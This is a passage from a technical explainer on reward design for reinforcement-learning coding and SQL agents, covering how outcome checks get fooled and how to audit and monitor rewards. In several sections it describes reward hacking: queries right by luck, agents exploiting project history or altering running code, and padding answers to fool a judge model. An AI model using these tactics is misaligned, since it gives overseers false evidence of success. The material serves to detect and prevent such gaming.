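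An agent that satisfies three of 12 requested checks earns 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns nothing, so an agent can't earn reward by breaking old features to add new ones. An empty patch also earns nothing, because the requested checks all fail on the original code. The other 700 tasks have no existing behaviour to protect, and their reward is the share of checks passed.

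The trained model improved on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, where the task is to add new features to real projects. These results compare the model before and after training, so they show that the training method works as a whole but not how much partial credit contributed.

| Developer or system | Task | What a failed attempt can earn |
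|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | SQL | 0.1 if the query runs |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Mathematics and code | Credit for the right format |
| DeepCoder | Competition programs | Nothing |
| *Rufus-Air* | Software and terminal tasks | Nothing |
| *Maco-RL* | Software changes | Nothing |
| *Maco-RL* | Office tasks | Its score, if below 0.70 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Software changes | Share of requested checks, if nothing breaks |
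| Mehta and colleagues | Terminal tasks | Share of checks |

These examples show that all-or-nothing rewards are currently used to train coding agents, and that at least one developer has successfully trained a very large model without them. The examples are too few to show what most developers do.

### Making successes frequent enough

An agent needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, where p is its chance of success on each attempt. The exact number is 14 at p = 0.2, 149 at p = 0.02 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. Developers can raise p, choose tasks where p is already high enough, or run more attempts.

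Supervised warm-up raises p by training the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. OmniSQL served this purpose for Arctic-Text2SQL-R1. DeepSeek collected thousands of warm-up examples, although it had trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, without any. Mehta and colleagues also skipped warm-up, but their model could already solve most SWE-Bench Pro problems. Warm-up seems hardest to skip when the agent has to follow an unfamiliar procedure. Dave and colleagues report that SQL-Trail, an agent that queries a database over several turns, never learned the multi-turn format without warm-up.

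Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty takes less compute than making the model better at all of them. *Rufus-Air* discards every group in which all attempts pass or all fail, then samples more tasks until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have had zero advantages anyway, so replacing them mainly keeps each update from relying on too few useful groups. This can take a lot of compute. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with groups of eight, 43% of groups provide no signal when the pass rate is 10%, and 66% provide none when it is 5%. At a 5% pass rate, the program would have to generate about 24 attempts for every eight it could use.

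In Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, Luo, Tan and colleagues instead filtered problems by difficulty before training, because discarding groups during training slows it down considerably. They also checked the problems themselves, having found that some popular datasets were too easy and others had flawed or missing tests. The resulting empty or misleading rewards made training unstable. They kept about 24,000 problems, each with an official solution that passed every test.

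Any such filter removes hard tasks along with the impossible ones. Yao and colleagues kept a synthetic question only if at least one of ten answers was correct. That rule keeps 89% of tasks that the model has a 20% chance of solving on each attempt, but only 18% of those it has a 2% chance of solving. A developer could run the filter again as the model improves, since some of the rejected tasks will have become solvable.

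More attempts per task help only if successes are scarce. Nie and colleagues greatly improved their mathematics model by raising the number of attempts per problem from four to eight. Yao and colleagues saw no significant improvement from raising the number from 16 to 24 or 32, probably because a model that answers more than 60% of questions correctly already succeeds at least once on most of those it can learn from. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) also starts with more attempts than usual under an outcome-only reward, mainly to deal with noise from the agent's coding tools. That was practical because its test environment returned results in 0.3 seconds on average and could handle 45,000 tool calls at once. In *Rufus-Air*, each reward requires an episode of tens to hundreds of tool calls followed by a full test run, and the developers trained this stage on only about 4,000 tasks.

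A curriculum puts easier tasks first, so that the policy has improved by the time it reaches the harder ones. Mehta and colleagues trained on the software changes before the terminal tasks because the original model passed slightly more of them. DeepCoder's curriculum instead increased the length limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 during training. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 54% to 58%, then to 60.6% when the model was allowed 64,000 tokens in testing. The team also left attempts that hit the limit out of the update, because an outcome reward would have penalised long reasoning that might have led to a correct answer. None of these projects reports results for the same training with the tasks in random order, so the benefit of curricula is plausible but not well measured here.

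### Whether small models and hard tasks need denser rewards

The usual objection to outcome-only rewards is that they suit strong models, but that small models and very hard tasks need denser rewards. On model size, Papicchio and colleagues found that large models do well with sparse rewards, while their smallest model gained most from partial credit. Pourreza and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points from partial credit. Dave and colleagues report that SQL-Trail learned more slowly and ended up less accurate without its rewards for useful intermediate steps.

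But a small model can learn from a nearly binary reward if it starts well, as the 7-billion-parameter version of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 did. And partial credit doesn't reliably help a weak model. Sijwali and Saha's small code model did worse when it got partial credit from the start than when it first had a pass-or-fail reward. A model's size probably matters less than how often it succeeds on the tasks it is given, though Papicchio and colleagues' smallest model was right about half the time before training and still benefited from partial credit in some set-ups.

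The argument is stronger for very hard tasks. If the policy never succeeds, a larger group only adds more zero rewards, and a difficulty filter discards the task. Warm-up requires existing good solutions. A curriculum might eventually make the task solvable, but only if easier tasks can teach the right skills. In all these cases, an outcome-verified reward provides no learning signal until the first success.

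Even then, the designer can reward parts of the result that a program has confirmed, as Mehta and colleagues do, rather than keywords or tool calls. Their tasks seem well suited to this. The original model's median failed run on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the requested tests, and 84% of failed runs broke nothing. An all-or-nothing reward would score such a run the same as an empty patch.

How well this works depends on whether each check corresponds to a real requirement. The experts who wrote these tasks made sure each one did. In the VeRPO experiments on competition problems, where easy tests far outnumbered hard ones, rewarding only the share of tests passed did worse than a pass-or-fail reward.

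## How outcome checks are fooled, and how to strengthen them

An outcome check can give full reward to a wrong attempt if the data happen not to expose the mistake, the rule for comparing results ignores it, the reference contains the same mistake, or no test covers it. GRPO then reinforces the attempt as strongly as a correct one.

### Queries that match by luck

In the Oslo example, the near copy without DISTINCT counts orders instead of customers, but the two counts are equal if nobody in Oslo ordered twice in 2025. If each customer has an independent 10% chance of ordering again, the wrong query returns the right number 59% of the time when the correct answer is five customers, but only about 0.5% of the time when it is 50. Lucky matches are therefore most common when a question covers a small part of the data, such as one city or one year.

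In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) report that their own agent earned full reward for an incorrect query. Asked how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, the agent counted distinct orders. Each buyer in its database had placed one order, so both counts were 10. On a copy of the database in which two customers had placed five orders between them, the query returned 15, but the right answer was 12. In the researchers' synthetic shop databases, 29.2% of realistic buggy queries passed the check when the database held 50 customers, compared with 0.8% at 500 customers and 0.24% at 5,000.

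Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, measured how often such matches earn reward when a large model trains on BIRD questions, as part of the project that produced ReViSQL-K2.6. They checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, a program that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. Over 300 training steps, it found such a database for 28.8% to 38.4% of the rewarded queries, with an average of 32.8%, and the share did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the question was how much a customer spends on an average book order. The reference query averaged the order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. Every order from that customer contained a single item, so the two averages were equal.

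VeriEQL turns both queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to find rows that satisfy them but lead to different results. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, give the example of one query that selects ids above 1 and another that selects ids above 2, which return different results on a table whose only row has id 2. They extended VeriEQL to handle more operations on dates and text, then used it to re-grade ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD. Measured accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%, and the ranking of the systems changed substantially.

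The 32.8% figure is the rate of disagreement with the reference, which can differ from the rate of wrong queries. Zhu and Choi limited the search to two rows per table, so it misses differences that appear only with three or more. But the solver may also construct a database that breaks a business rule missing from the schema, and the rejected query could still be right on any realistic data.

Because VeriEQL sometimes times out and can't handle every kind of SQL, Zhu and Choi subtract only 0.2 from the reward, rather than withholding it entirely, when a query returns the right result but fails the equivalence check. How much this discourages queries that are right by luck depends on the other attempts in the group. Under the standard GRPO formula, if all eight attempts return the right result and three fail the equivalence check, those three have an advantage of −1.29. If four attempts return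 the wrong result, two are equivalent to the reference and two are right by luck, the last two still have an advantage of +0.77. The penalty therefore works best on questions that the model already answers reliably.

An outcome reward also can't show whether the model used background information, such as a note that "sodium-free" means exactly zero sodium, or guessed. Zhu and Choi therefore penalize the model for skipping the analysis of this information. In a pilot, ignoring the information explained 8 of 33 failures before the penalties and 1 of 23 after them. The penalties depend only on whether the required passages appear in the model's output, so a model could in principle avoid them by writing the passages and then disregarding them. Together, the penalties and the equivalence check raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on two expert-corrected versions of a BIRD test set. Zhu and Choi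 didn't test the two separately on these benchmarks, so how much of the gain came from catching lucky matches is unknown.

### Grading on hidden copies of the database

Rai and colleagues run the agent's final query on the original database and on two or three altered copies that the agent never sees. In the strict form of their reward, a query earns 1 if its result matches the reference query's on every database, and 0 otherwise.

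Each copy changes the part of the data that the question is about. Some changes, such as adding customers in the relevant city, alter the right answer and so catch hard-coded answers. An agent that can explore the database might find that the answer is 12 and submit a query that just returns 12. That query passes on the original database but fails when the right answer changes. Other changes leave the right answer the same but expose a particular bug. An extra order from an existing customer catches queries that count orders instead of customers, and splitting a payment into two instalments catches queries whose joins count the same item twice.

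Before training anything on this reward, they audited it on 1,302 questions with queries whose correctness they already knew:

- 2,847 correct queries
- 1,814 buggy queries, made by introducing 13 kinds of realistic mistake into the reference queries
- 2,839 constructed hacks, of which 1,302 returned the answer as a constant, 1,302 returned no rows and 235 selected the right rows by their id numbers

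The table shows how many queries of each kind earned full reward. A set comparison ignores duplicate rows, while a strict comparison counts them. The researchers picked the "random copies" by taking one copy of each type at random. They picked the "chosen copies" by using their knowledge of the bugs to find the most revealing copies.

| Comparison | Databases | Buggy queries paid in full | Hacks paid in full | Correct queries rejected |
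|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | Original only | 37.5% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Strict | Original only | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Set | Original and random copies | 27.2% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Strict | Original and random copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Strict | Original and chosen copies | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0 |

With the strict comparison, adding random copies of the database cut the share of buggy queries that earned full reward from 29.5% to 16.8%, and the share of hacks that did from 54.1% to 1.9%. On the original database alone, every constant and every list of ids passed. With the copies, no constant passed, but 54 of the 235 id lists (23%) still did, because the altered copy happened to keep the same ids. These 54 make up the entire remaining 1.9%.

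The result for buggy queries is weaker, a relative cut of 43% against the researchers' preset target of 50%. A random copy helps only if its change exposes the bug. Among queries that failed to subtract refunds, the share earning full reward fell only from 54.5% to 37.7%, and among those that wrongly included all customers, it stayed at 40.0%. The 1.5% in the last row is optimistic, because nobody knows in advance which bugs a model will produce.

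The copies don't need to target known bugs, though. Copies from another program, written without reference to the bug types, let through 17.2% of buggy queries and 2.3% of hacks. A larger database is not a good substitute. A single database of 150 customers, as large as the original and two copies together, let through only 7.8% of buggy queries, fewer than the random copies did. But it let through every constant and every list of ids. More data makes accidental matches rarer, but an agent can still look up an answer and copy it.

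The check rejected none of the 2,847 correct queries, which is encouraging, but the audit's design favoured this result. The researchers kept a question only if the reference query and its alternative wordings in SQL agreed on every database, including the altered copies. The correct queries probably came from those alternatives, in which case this selection partly guaranteed that none would be rejected. On a real database, an altered copy might break an assumption that a correct query reasonably relies on, causing the check to reject it.

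The weakness also appears outside synthetic databases. Rai and colleagues re-graded answers from eight published systems on Spider and found that 8.1% to 14.9% of the answers that passed on the original database failed on at least one of several extra databases. These figures are upper limits on the share of wrong answers that had passed, since some failures come from tied results or ambiguous references. They also found a loophole in AgentTune, an open-source training tool. On 314 questions whose answer was yes, its reward gave the same score to a constant "yes" with a query padded by a meaningless condition as it did to SQL that actually worked out the answer. The maintainers have since accepted a fix.

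### Training on the stronger check

In this study, a reward that was harder to fool did not train a better agent. Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model using GRPO, once with the ordinary single-database reward and once with hidden copies, and repeated both runs with three random seeds, keeping everything else the same. The training runs used a milder form of the hidden-copy reward than the audit. A query that matched on the original database earned a reward equal to the fraction of copies on which it also matched, so with two copies it could earn 0, 0.5 or 1. The training runs also used the chosen copies instead of random ones.

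The test had 331 questions of types the model hadn't trained on. A query counted as correct only if it matched on the original database and on four more copies from a different program. The model scored 9.4% before this training.

| Seed | Single database | Hidden copies | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 |

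The researchers calculated the differences before rounding. Over the three seeds together, the agents trained on the stronger reward did worse, and none of them improved on the starting model. Treating each seed as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval from −13.7 to +7.3 points, so the stronger reward could have done harm, helped or made no difference. On Spider, the agents trained with hidden copies did slightly better, at 29.3% against 27.8%, but that interval also includes zero. On both tests, one seed, seed 1, showed the opposite of the combined result.

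The null result probably occurred because the two rewards were nearly the same. During training, 84% to 88% of attempts matched on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of those matches failed on a hidden copy, so the rewards disagreed on about 5% to 7% of attempts. Both rewards also gave the model little to learn from. In one run of 240 groups, the reward with hidden copies gave a non-zero advantage in 28 groups, and the single-database reward would have done so in 26. In the other groups, every attempt in a group earned the same reward. The training questions were too easy for this model, and most of the test questions were too hard.

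They also trained on 36 hard questions, chosen so that 89% of the starting model's matches were lucky. Under the single-database reward, the share of attempts that matched by luck rose from 58.8% to 72.9% during training. Under the strict form of the stronger reward, it stayed at about 53%. This is the study's most direct evidence that an ordinary execution reward can reinforce lucky queries and that hidden copies can prevent it, though it comes from one seed. Hidden copies did not improve accuracy on the test questions (6.3% with them, 7.1% without), because withholding reward from a lucky query doesn't help the model find the right one.

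Partial credit would have supplied more signal, but it would also have given the buggy queries higher rewards. The researchers calculated that these queries would have received 0.65 or 0.66 on average under the partial-credit rewards they considered, compared with 0.30 under the single-database reward. They did not train on the partial-credit rewards.

Another of their experiments helps explain when a loophole spreads. They planted a table of saved answers in each database and trained the model on examples, some of which read this table, until the model read it in 16.9% of test attempts. The saved answers were right for the original database but not for the copies. After GRPO training, the rate fell to 2.1% under the single-database reward and 1.5% under the reward that also used the copies. During training with the single-database reward, attempts that read the table received an average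 reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for other attempts. Training therefore favored honest queries over reading the table. Honest queries would not have had this advantage on questions that the model can't solve honestly.

### Comparing results too loosely

BIRD usually compares query results as sets, which ignores row order and duplicates. If the question asks for a list of customers without repeats, a query that lists the same customer five times still passes. The comparison also rejects a correct table if its columns are in a different order.

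In the audit by Rai and colleagues, all 203 buggy queries that lacked a necessary DISTINCT passed the set comparison on the original database. Counting duplicates cut the share that passed to 28.6%, and adding random copies of the database cut it to 7.4%. Counting duplicates catches repeated rows in the result, while testing on another database catches queries whose totals were correct on the original only by chance.

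*DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter comparison called robust execution match. If the reference query contains ORDER BY, the SQL instruction for sorting, the rows of the two results must be in the same order. Otherwise, the program lines up the rows as well as it can. It then pairs the columns by name, or by content where the names differ, and lowers the score for any extra rows or columns. Only a perfect score counts as a match.

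They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each comparison as its reward and graded both versions on BIRD in both ways.

| Comparison used in training | Accuracy, usual comparison | Accuracy, stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| Stricter | 69.6 | 66.7 |

The stricter reward added 3.0 points under the stricter comparison and 0.4 under the usual one. The 0.4-point gain is close to the normal variation between repeated tests of one model, so it mainly shows that the stricter reward did no harm by the benchmark's own measure. The 3.0-point gain is more convincing because the model trained on the usual comparison had trouble with questions that need DISTINCT or ORDER BY, where that comparison can't detect mistakes.

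Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is still a proxy for checking whether two queries are equivalent. If the reference query sorts its rows unnecessarily, the comparison will reject a correct query that returns them in a different order. It can also match columns by their content, so a query that swaps home goals and away goals may pass.

No single comparison suits every question. If a question asks for "any two papers by this author", almost any reference query picks two papers arbitrarily, and both comparisons reject a different valid pair. Zhu and Choi therefore labelled each training question with the comparison it needs. For most questions, this is a set comparison. Answers to ranking questions must match the reference order, and answers to "any two" questions can be any part of the full list that has the right size.

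### Mistakes that never change the result

Some faults in a query don't affect its result on any database the checker might use. Suppose the question is how many female students are enrolled. One query counts them from the students table, while another also joins a courses table it doesn't need. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues use this example to introduce what they call reward blindness. If the extra join leaves the count unchanged, both queries earn a reward of 1, although the second is slower and will break if someone later changes the courses table.

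For a given kind of error, they define a reward's sensitivity as

|average reward of queries with the error − average reward of queries without it|

If the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error have the same average advantage as queries without it, so on average the update does not directly push the error rate up or down. The rate can still change by chance, or because the error tends to occur with something the reward detects. For example, if a model adds needless joins mostly in queries that also contain errors the reward detects, training may reduce both.

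The argument is sound, but the evidence for its importance comes from simulation and from a reanalysis of published error counts. The researchers didn't train a language model. They simulated a policy with two error probabilities, starting at 0.3 for filter conditions and 0.2 for joins. When join errors never affected the result, an execution reward left their rate at 0.20 after 2,000 steps, while the rate of filter errors fell to 0.004. When 30% of join errors affected the result, the join error rate fell to 0.054 within 500 steps. Since the simulation treats the two errors as independent, it mostly confirms the algebra.

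In the reanalysis of four prompted systems, an automatic detector flagged joins that looked unnecessarily complicated in 5.1% to 11.9% of queries. For the most accurate system, nearly half of the flagged queries returned the correct result, so many of them were clumsy but correct. Whether a designer should care about clumsy queries depends on what the queries are for. An outcome-verified reward checks only the result, so it accepts clumsy queries that return the correct one, just as it accepts both correct queries in the Oslo example.

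Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues propose giving at least half the reward for the right result and the rest for passing a set of error detectors. In their simulation, this reduced join errors to 0.021 by step 500, or 0.033 when the detectors made frequent mistakes. With these weights, a wrong query can at most tie with a correct one. But wrong queries still earn credit for passing detectors, so when every query in a group is wrong, training can reinforce the ones that pass the most.

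### Wrong reference answers

Hidden copies and strict comparisons depend on a correct reference, and in BIRD the reference is often wrong. Thinking Machines reports an expert audit of about 2,500 randomly chosen training items, in which 61.1% had at least one error. The reference query was wrong in 52.1%, the question was flawed in 26.2%, and the background information was wrong in 18.2%. Some of the faults are blatant. For example, one question asks how many men have posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query sets the threshold at 10 likes and counts a man once for every tweet above it. Others are disputable, such as whether to list all the films that tie for first place. But the auditors required each corrected query to return a different result from the original, so the corrections aren't just differences of style.

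A wrong reference causes both false rejects and false accepts. If seven attempts in a group are correct and the eighth makes the same mistake as the reference, GRPO reinforces the eighth as the only success and makes the seven correct ones less likely. The model then learns the annotators' mistakes. Zhu and Choi found that a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it.

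Their comparison of training sets suggests that the damage can be severe. Their starting model, Kimi-K2.6, gained 7.2 and 5.0 points on the two expert-corrected test sets when it trained on the corrected items with a plain execution reward. It lost 7.0 and 5.0 points when it trained on the original BIRD data with the extra reward terms, even though that set was 3.8 times as large. Many models, including Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, have trained on BIRD and improved on its uncorrected test questions, but some of that improvement may have come from learning to repeat BIRD's errors.

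The corrected training and test sets come partly from the same research group, so a model trained on one may also have learned that group's views on ties and duplicates. Results on Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider by another team, reduce this concern. A 235-billion-parameter model scored 12 and 14 points higher on two versions of that benchmark when trained on the corrected items than when trained on the original data.

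Automatic filtering removes only some of the errors. In the audit, a language model that could run its own test queries found only 24.5% of all errors, although 90.6% of its flags were correct. The filter that Pourreza and colleagues used for *Reasoning-SQL*, which removed about 15% of BIRD's training pairs, may also have missed many errors. If 52.1% of the reference queries are wrong, about 44% of the remaining ones would still be wrong even if every pair the filter removed had a wrong query.

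Test questions have the same problem. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the development set, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries. They corrected a sample of 100 BIRD development questions and re-tested 16 systems. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32. With 100 questions, a score has a standard error of four or five points, so part of the reshuffling is noise. But the rankings on the uncorrected sample correlated at 0.85 with those on the full development set, which suggests that sample size isn't the main explanation. Many partial-credit experiments report gains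 of only one or two points on BIRD, which are hard to interpret when so many of the answers are wrong.

Searching for databases on which two queries return different results can also reveal errors in reference queries. In a BIRD question about the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level, the condition in the reference query doesn't do what its author intended, because the database treats part of it as false. Klopfenstein and colleagues found that all ten systems they tested wrote queries that weren't equivalent to this reference. When they examined such disagreements, the reference was often wrong. Automatically penalising every query that fails an equivalence check would therefore make the reward worse if the references haven't been corrected.

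Zhu and Choi examined 64 failures of their final model and attributed 44 to questions with more than one reasonable meaning. "Fresno schools", for example, could mean schools in the city or the county of Fresno. Changing the checker can't settle which meaning was intended, so a designer has to rewrite the question or accept several answers.

### Incomplete tests and tests that an agent can change

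Code is checked with tests instead of a reference query, and tests can be incomplete in the same way that a single database can. The near-solution to the repeated-item task lacks only the line that returns −1 when nothing repeats, so it would pass and earn full reward if every list in the test suite contained a repeat. Tests can also be wrong. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which generates harder tests for competition problems, documents both kinds of error in an existing collection called TACO, including wrong programs that its tests accepted and a correct one that they rejected.

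An agent that works inside a software project may also be able to reach the material that the check depends on. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists documented cases from several benchmarks. On SWE-bench, agents exploited a project's stored history, and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they altered other code while it was running. More tests don't help against an agent that can look up the answer or change how the program measures its work. The remedy is to keep that material out of the agent's reach, for example by removing later versions of the project from its history and running the final tests in a clean environment with files the agent never had access to.

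An agent can also fool a language model that does part of the checking. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that carry out everyday digital tasks, reports training experiments that used the benchmark's checker as a reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code-like text, which led the judging model to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped this.

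Hacks of this kind may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports that an earlier study, *School of Reward Hacks*, showed that fine-tuning a model on examples of reward hacking can induce other misaligned behaviour. This is a reason to take exploited tests seriously even when the task is unimportant. The result doesn't show that rewarding honest mistakes that happen to pass has the same effect, because the model in the study was trained to imitate hacking.

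One way to find gaps in a test suite is to break a correct program and see whether any test fails. Deleting the last line of a correct solution to the repeated-item task would show that the suite needs a test that uses a list without repeats. A system called Automated Compliance Hardener uses language models to generate faulty versions of a program that pass the existing tests, then to write new tests that fail on the faulty versions and pass on the original. It also checks that the new tests give consistent results. The new tests protect only against the kinds of fault that the language models introduce. Because the method assumes the original program is correct, the new tests can also end up requiring its bugs.

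## Testing a reward before training and watching it during training

A designer can test a whole reward function before training by using it to score answers of known quality, just as deliberately broken programs can test a test suite. This costs a small fraction of what a training run does, but it won't find every loophole, so the designer also has to watch for gaming during training.

### Scoring answers of known quality

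For a sample of the training tasks, the designer collects three kinds of answer:

- correct answers written in different ways, including some that look nothing like the reference
- near misses with a single bug, such as a missing DISTINCT or a wrong comparison
- useless answers, such as an empty answer, a constant, a query that returns the whole table or a list of likely keywords

The code that will compute the reward in training then scores them all, with the same weights, gates and parsing rules, and logs each term separately. Two rates summarise the results:

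false-accept rate = wrong answers that earn full reward / all wrong answers

false-reject rate = correct answers that don't earn full reward / all correct answers

The designer should also look for wrong answers that score higher than correct ones, and for useless answers that score higher than near misses. GRPO would reinforce those useless answers when no attempt in the group is correct.

In this invented example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. The reference answer is `return max(items) if items else 0`. The overlap score is the Jaccard similarity of the distinct words and numbers in the two answers, ignoring punctuation. The suite has ten tests: an empty list, two lists whose largest number is 0, and seven whose largest number is positive.

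| Answer | Correct? | Overlap | Share of tests | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return max(items, default=0)` | Yes | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1 |
| `return sorted(items)[-1] if items else 0` | Yes | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1 |
| `return max(items + [0])` | No, fails if all numbers are negative | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1 |
| `return max(items)` | No, crashes on an empty list | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0 |
| `return 0` | No | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
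| `return "max items if else 0"` | No, returns a list of keywords | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0 |

The overlap score gives full marks to one of the four wrong answers and to neither of the correct ones, so its false-accept rate is 25% and its false-reject rate is 100%. Two wrong answers score higher than both correct ones. If these six answers formed a GRPO group, the correct answer at the top of the table would score below the group's average of 0.62, and the update would make the model less likely to produce it.

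The other two scores both have a false-accept rate of 25% and a false-reject rate of zero. The false accept occurs because no list in the tests contains only negative numbers. Adding one such list brings both false-accept rates to zero. The share of tests passed would then be 0.91 for each near miss and 0.27 for the constant, which is a sensible order. The lopsided suite for the repeated-item task gave the opposite order, so the designer has to check each set of tests.

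### Finding wrong answers that nobody thought of

A few handwritten answers will miss many of a checker's mistakes, but a program can generate more answers to test. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, describes fuzzing a checker, which means running it on many automatically altered answers. A stricter checker scores the same answers, and the designer inspects any that only the original accepts. Ray demonstrated the method on deliberately faulty checkers. One code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 once it stopped treating printed text as a returned value, and none once it also ran hidden tests. Because the faults were deliberate, these results don't show how common such faults are.

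Making a checker stricter can also reduce the number of answers it can read. Ray ran two existing mathematics checkers on the same 100 answers, 60 of which were wrong. The stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers, while the other accepted 10, but the stricter one could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the other. A third checker, for software commands, rejected all 80 wrong answers only because it couldn't read any of them, so results should list unreadable answers in a separate column.

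A language model can also search for wrong answers that pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models attack the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran each passing patch alongside the correct one to compare their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently for 22.4% of the tasks, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. A false-accept rate measured this way therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

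Both attackers saw part of the correct patch, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, the stronger model's figure fell to 32.0%. Some of the differing patches may also be valid alternatives. Comparing behaviour is still much better than assuming that every patch from an attacker is wrong, because 31% of the passing "exploits" that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing the correct patch were the correct patch.

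Step rewards need a different test, because the same final state can follow from different histories. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) uses 15 pairs of attempts that end with the same goals met to reveal scores that count progress the agent later undid. A score based on the most progress reached at any point gave the misleading attempt an average of 0.252 more than the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also missed all 14 cases in which an agent undid real progress, while two language-model judges detected 10 and 12 of them. A score based only on the final state passes both tests by design.

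### Why the error rate is not enough

A low false-accept rate doesn't guarantee safe training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers and concludes that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. In one study it cites, reversing the rewards for a random 40% of questions lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and the model ended with 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%.

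Wrong answers that are easy to produce on any task, such as constants and keyword lists, are therefore more worrying than rare bugs on a few tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the milder kind of error, rare bugs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, with rewards from either the original tests, about three per task, or about 100 extra tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task and counted the false accepts, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would have false accepts during training, with a correlation of 0.80.

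Yet the weaker tests did almost no measurable harm. Over five seeds, the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks than the one trained on the stronger tests, although false accepts had raised its training reward by 8.37 points. The wrong programs that passed looked like honest mistakes that the untrained model already made, and they didn't become more common over 400 steps. This suggests that small gaps in tests do little harm, at least for small models and short training runs. It also shows that an audit can predict where a reward will be wrong without predicting how much the errors will affect training.

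### What to plot during training

The main warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while correctness on a held-out check stalls or falls. The check has to differ from the reward and never contribute to it. It could use extra tests, hidden copies of a database like those Rai and colleagues used, or a sample of attempts that people have labelled.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the *proxy gap* as the reward minus true performance, when both are on the same scale. The gap can be large before training starts, so its growth during training is more informative than its size. But the designer still needs separate curves for the reward and true performance, because the gap can widen either when performance falls or when it rises more slowly than the reward.

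| What to plot | Possible sign of gaming |
|---|---|
| Each reward term separately | An easy term rises while the outcome term stays flat or falls |
| Held-out correctness | It stalls or falls while the total reward rises |
| Length of answers | Answers keep growing, as in the critique model that gamed recall |
| Repetition | The same passage, query or command appears again and again |
| Number of turns | Episodes drift towards the turn limit, or towards the fewest turns that earn the step rewards |
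| Action frequencies | One action crowds out the rest, as test runs did in the Stanford repair agent |
| Groups with no correct attempt | Their share stays high, so partial credit is driving most updates |

Of these signs, only falling held-out correctness is proof of gaming. Answers may get longer because the model is reasoning more carefully, and an agent may take more turns because it has learned to check its work. The highest-scoring attempts are worth reading regularly to find out which explanation is right.

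In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) combined two of these measurements to determine when gaming began. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a language-model judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 for one planted habit, such as praising its own answer. They counted gaming as having begun once both the proxy gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the habit had crossed set thresholds. The model learned the habit in six of eight settings and had not learned it in the other two by the end of training. In the six, gaming began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and a pilot run of 100 steps would have missed most of these cases.

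### Why one run is not enough

Whether a policy finds a loophole depends partly on which attempts it happens to sample. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed under the same faulty judge, mostly into giving empty answers. A designer who ran only one seed would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

If a loophole spreads in a fraction h of training runs, the chance that it spreads in none of n independent runs is (1 − h)ⁿ. For h = 0.5, that chance is 12.5% with three runs and about 3% with five. For h = 0.2, it is 51% with three runs, and getting it below 5% takes 14. Few projects can do that many full-sized runs, which is another reason to look for loopholes before training. Multiple seeds are also needed to judge whether a repair worked, since the absence of gaming in one run may be luck.

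### Auditing some of the accepted answers

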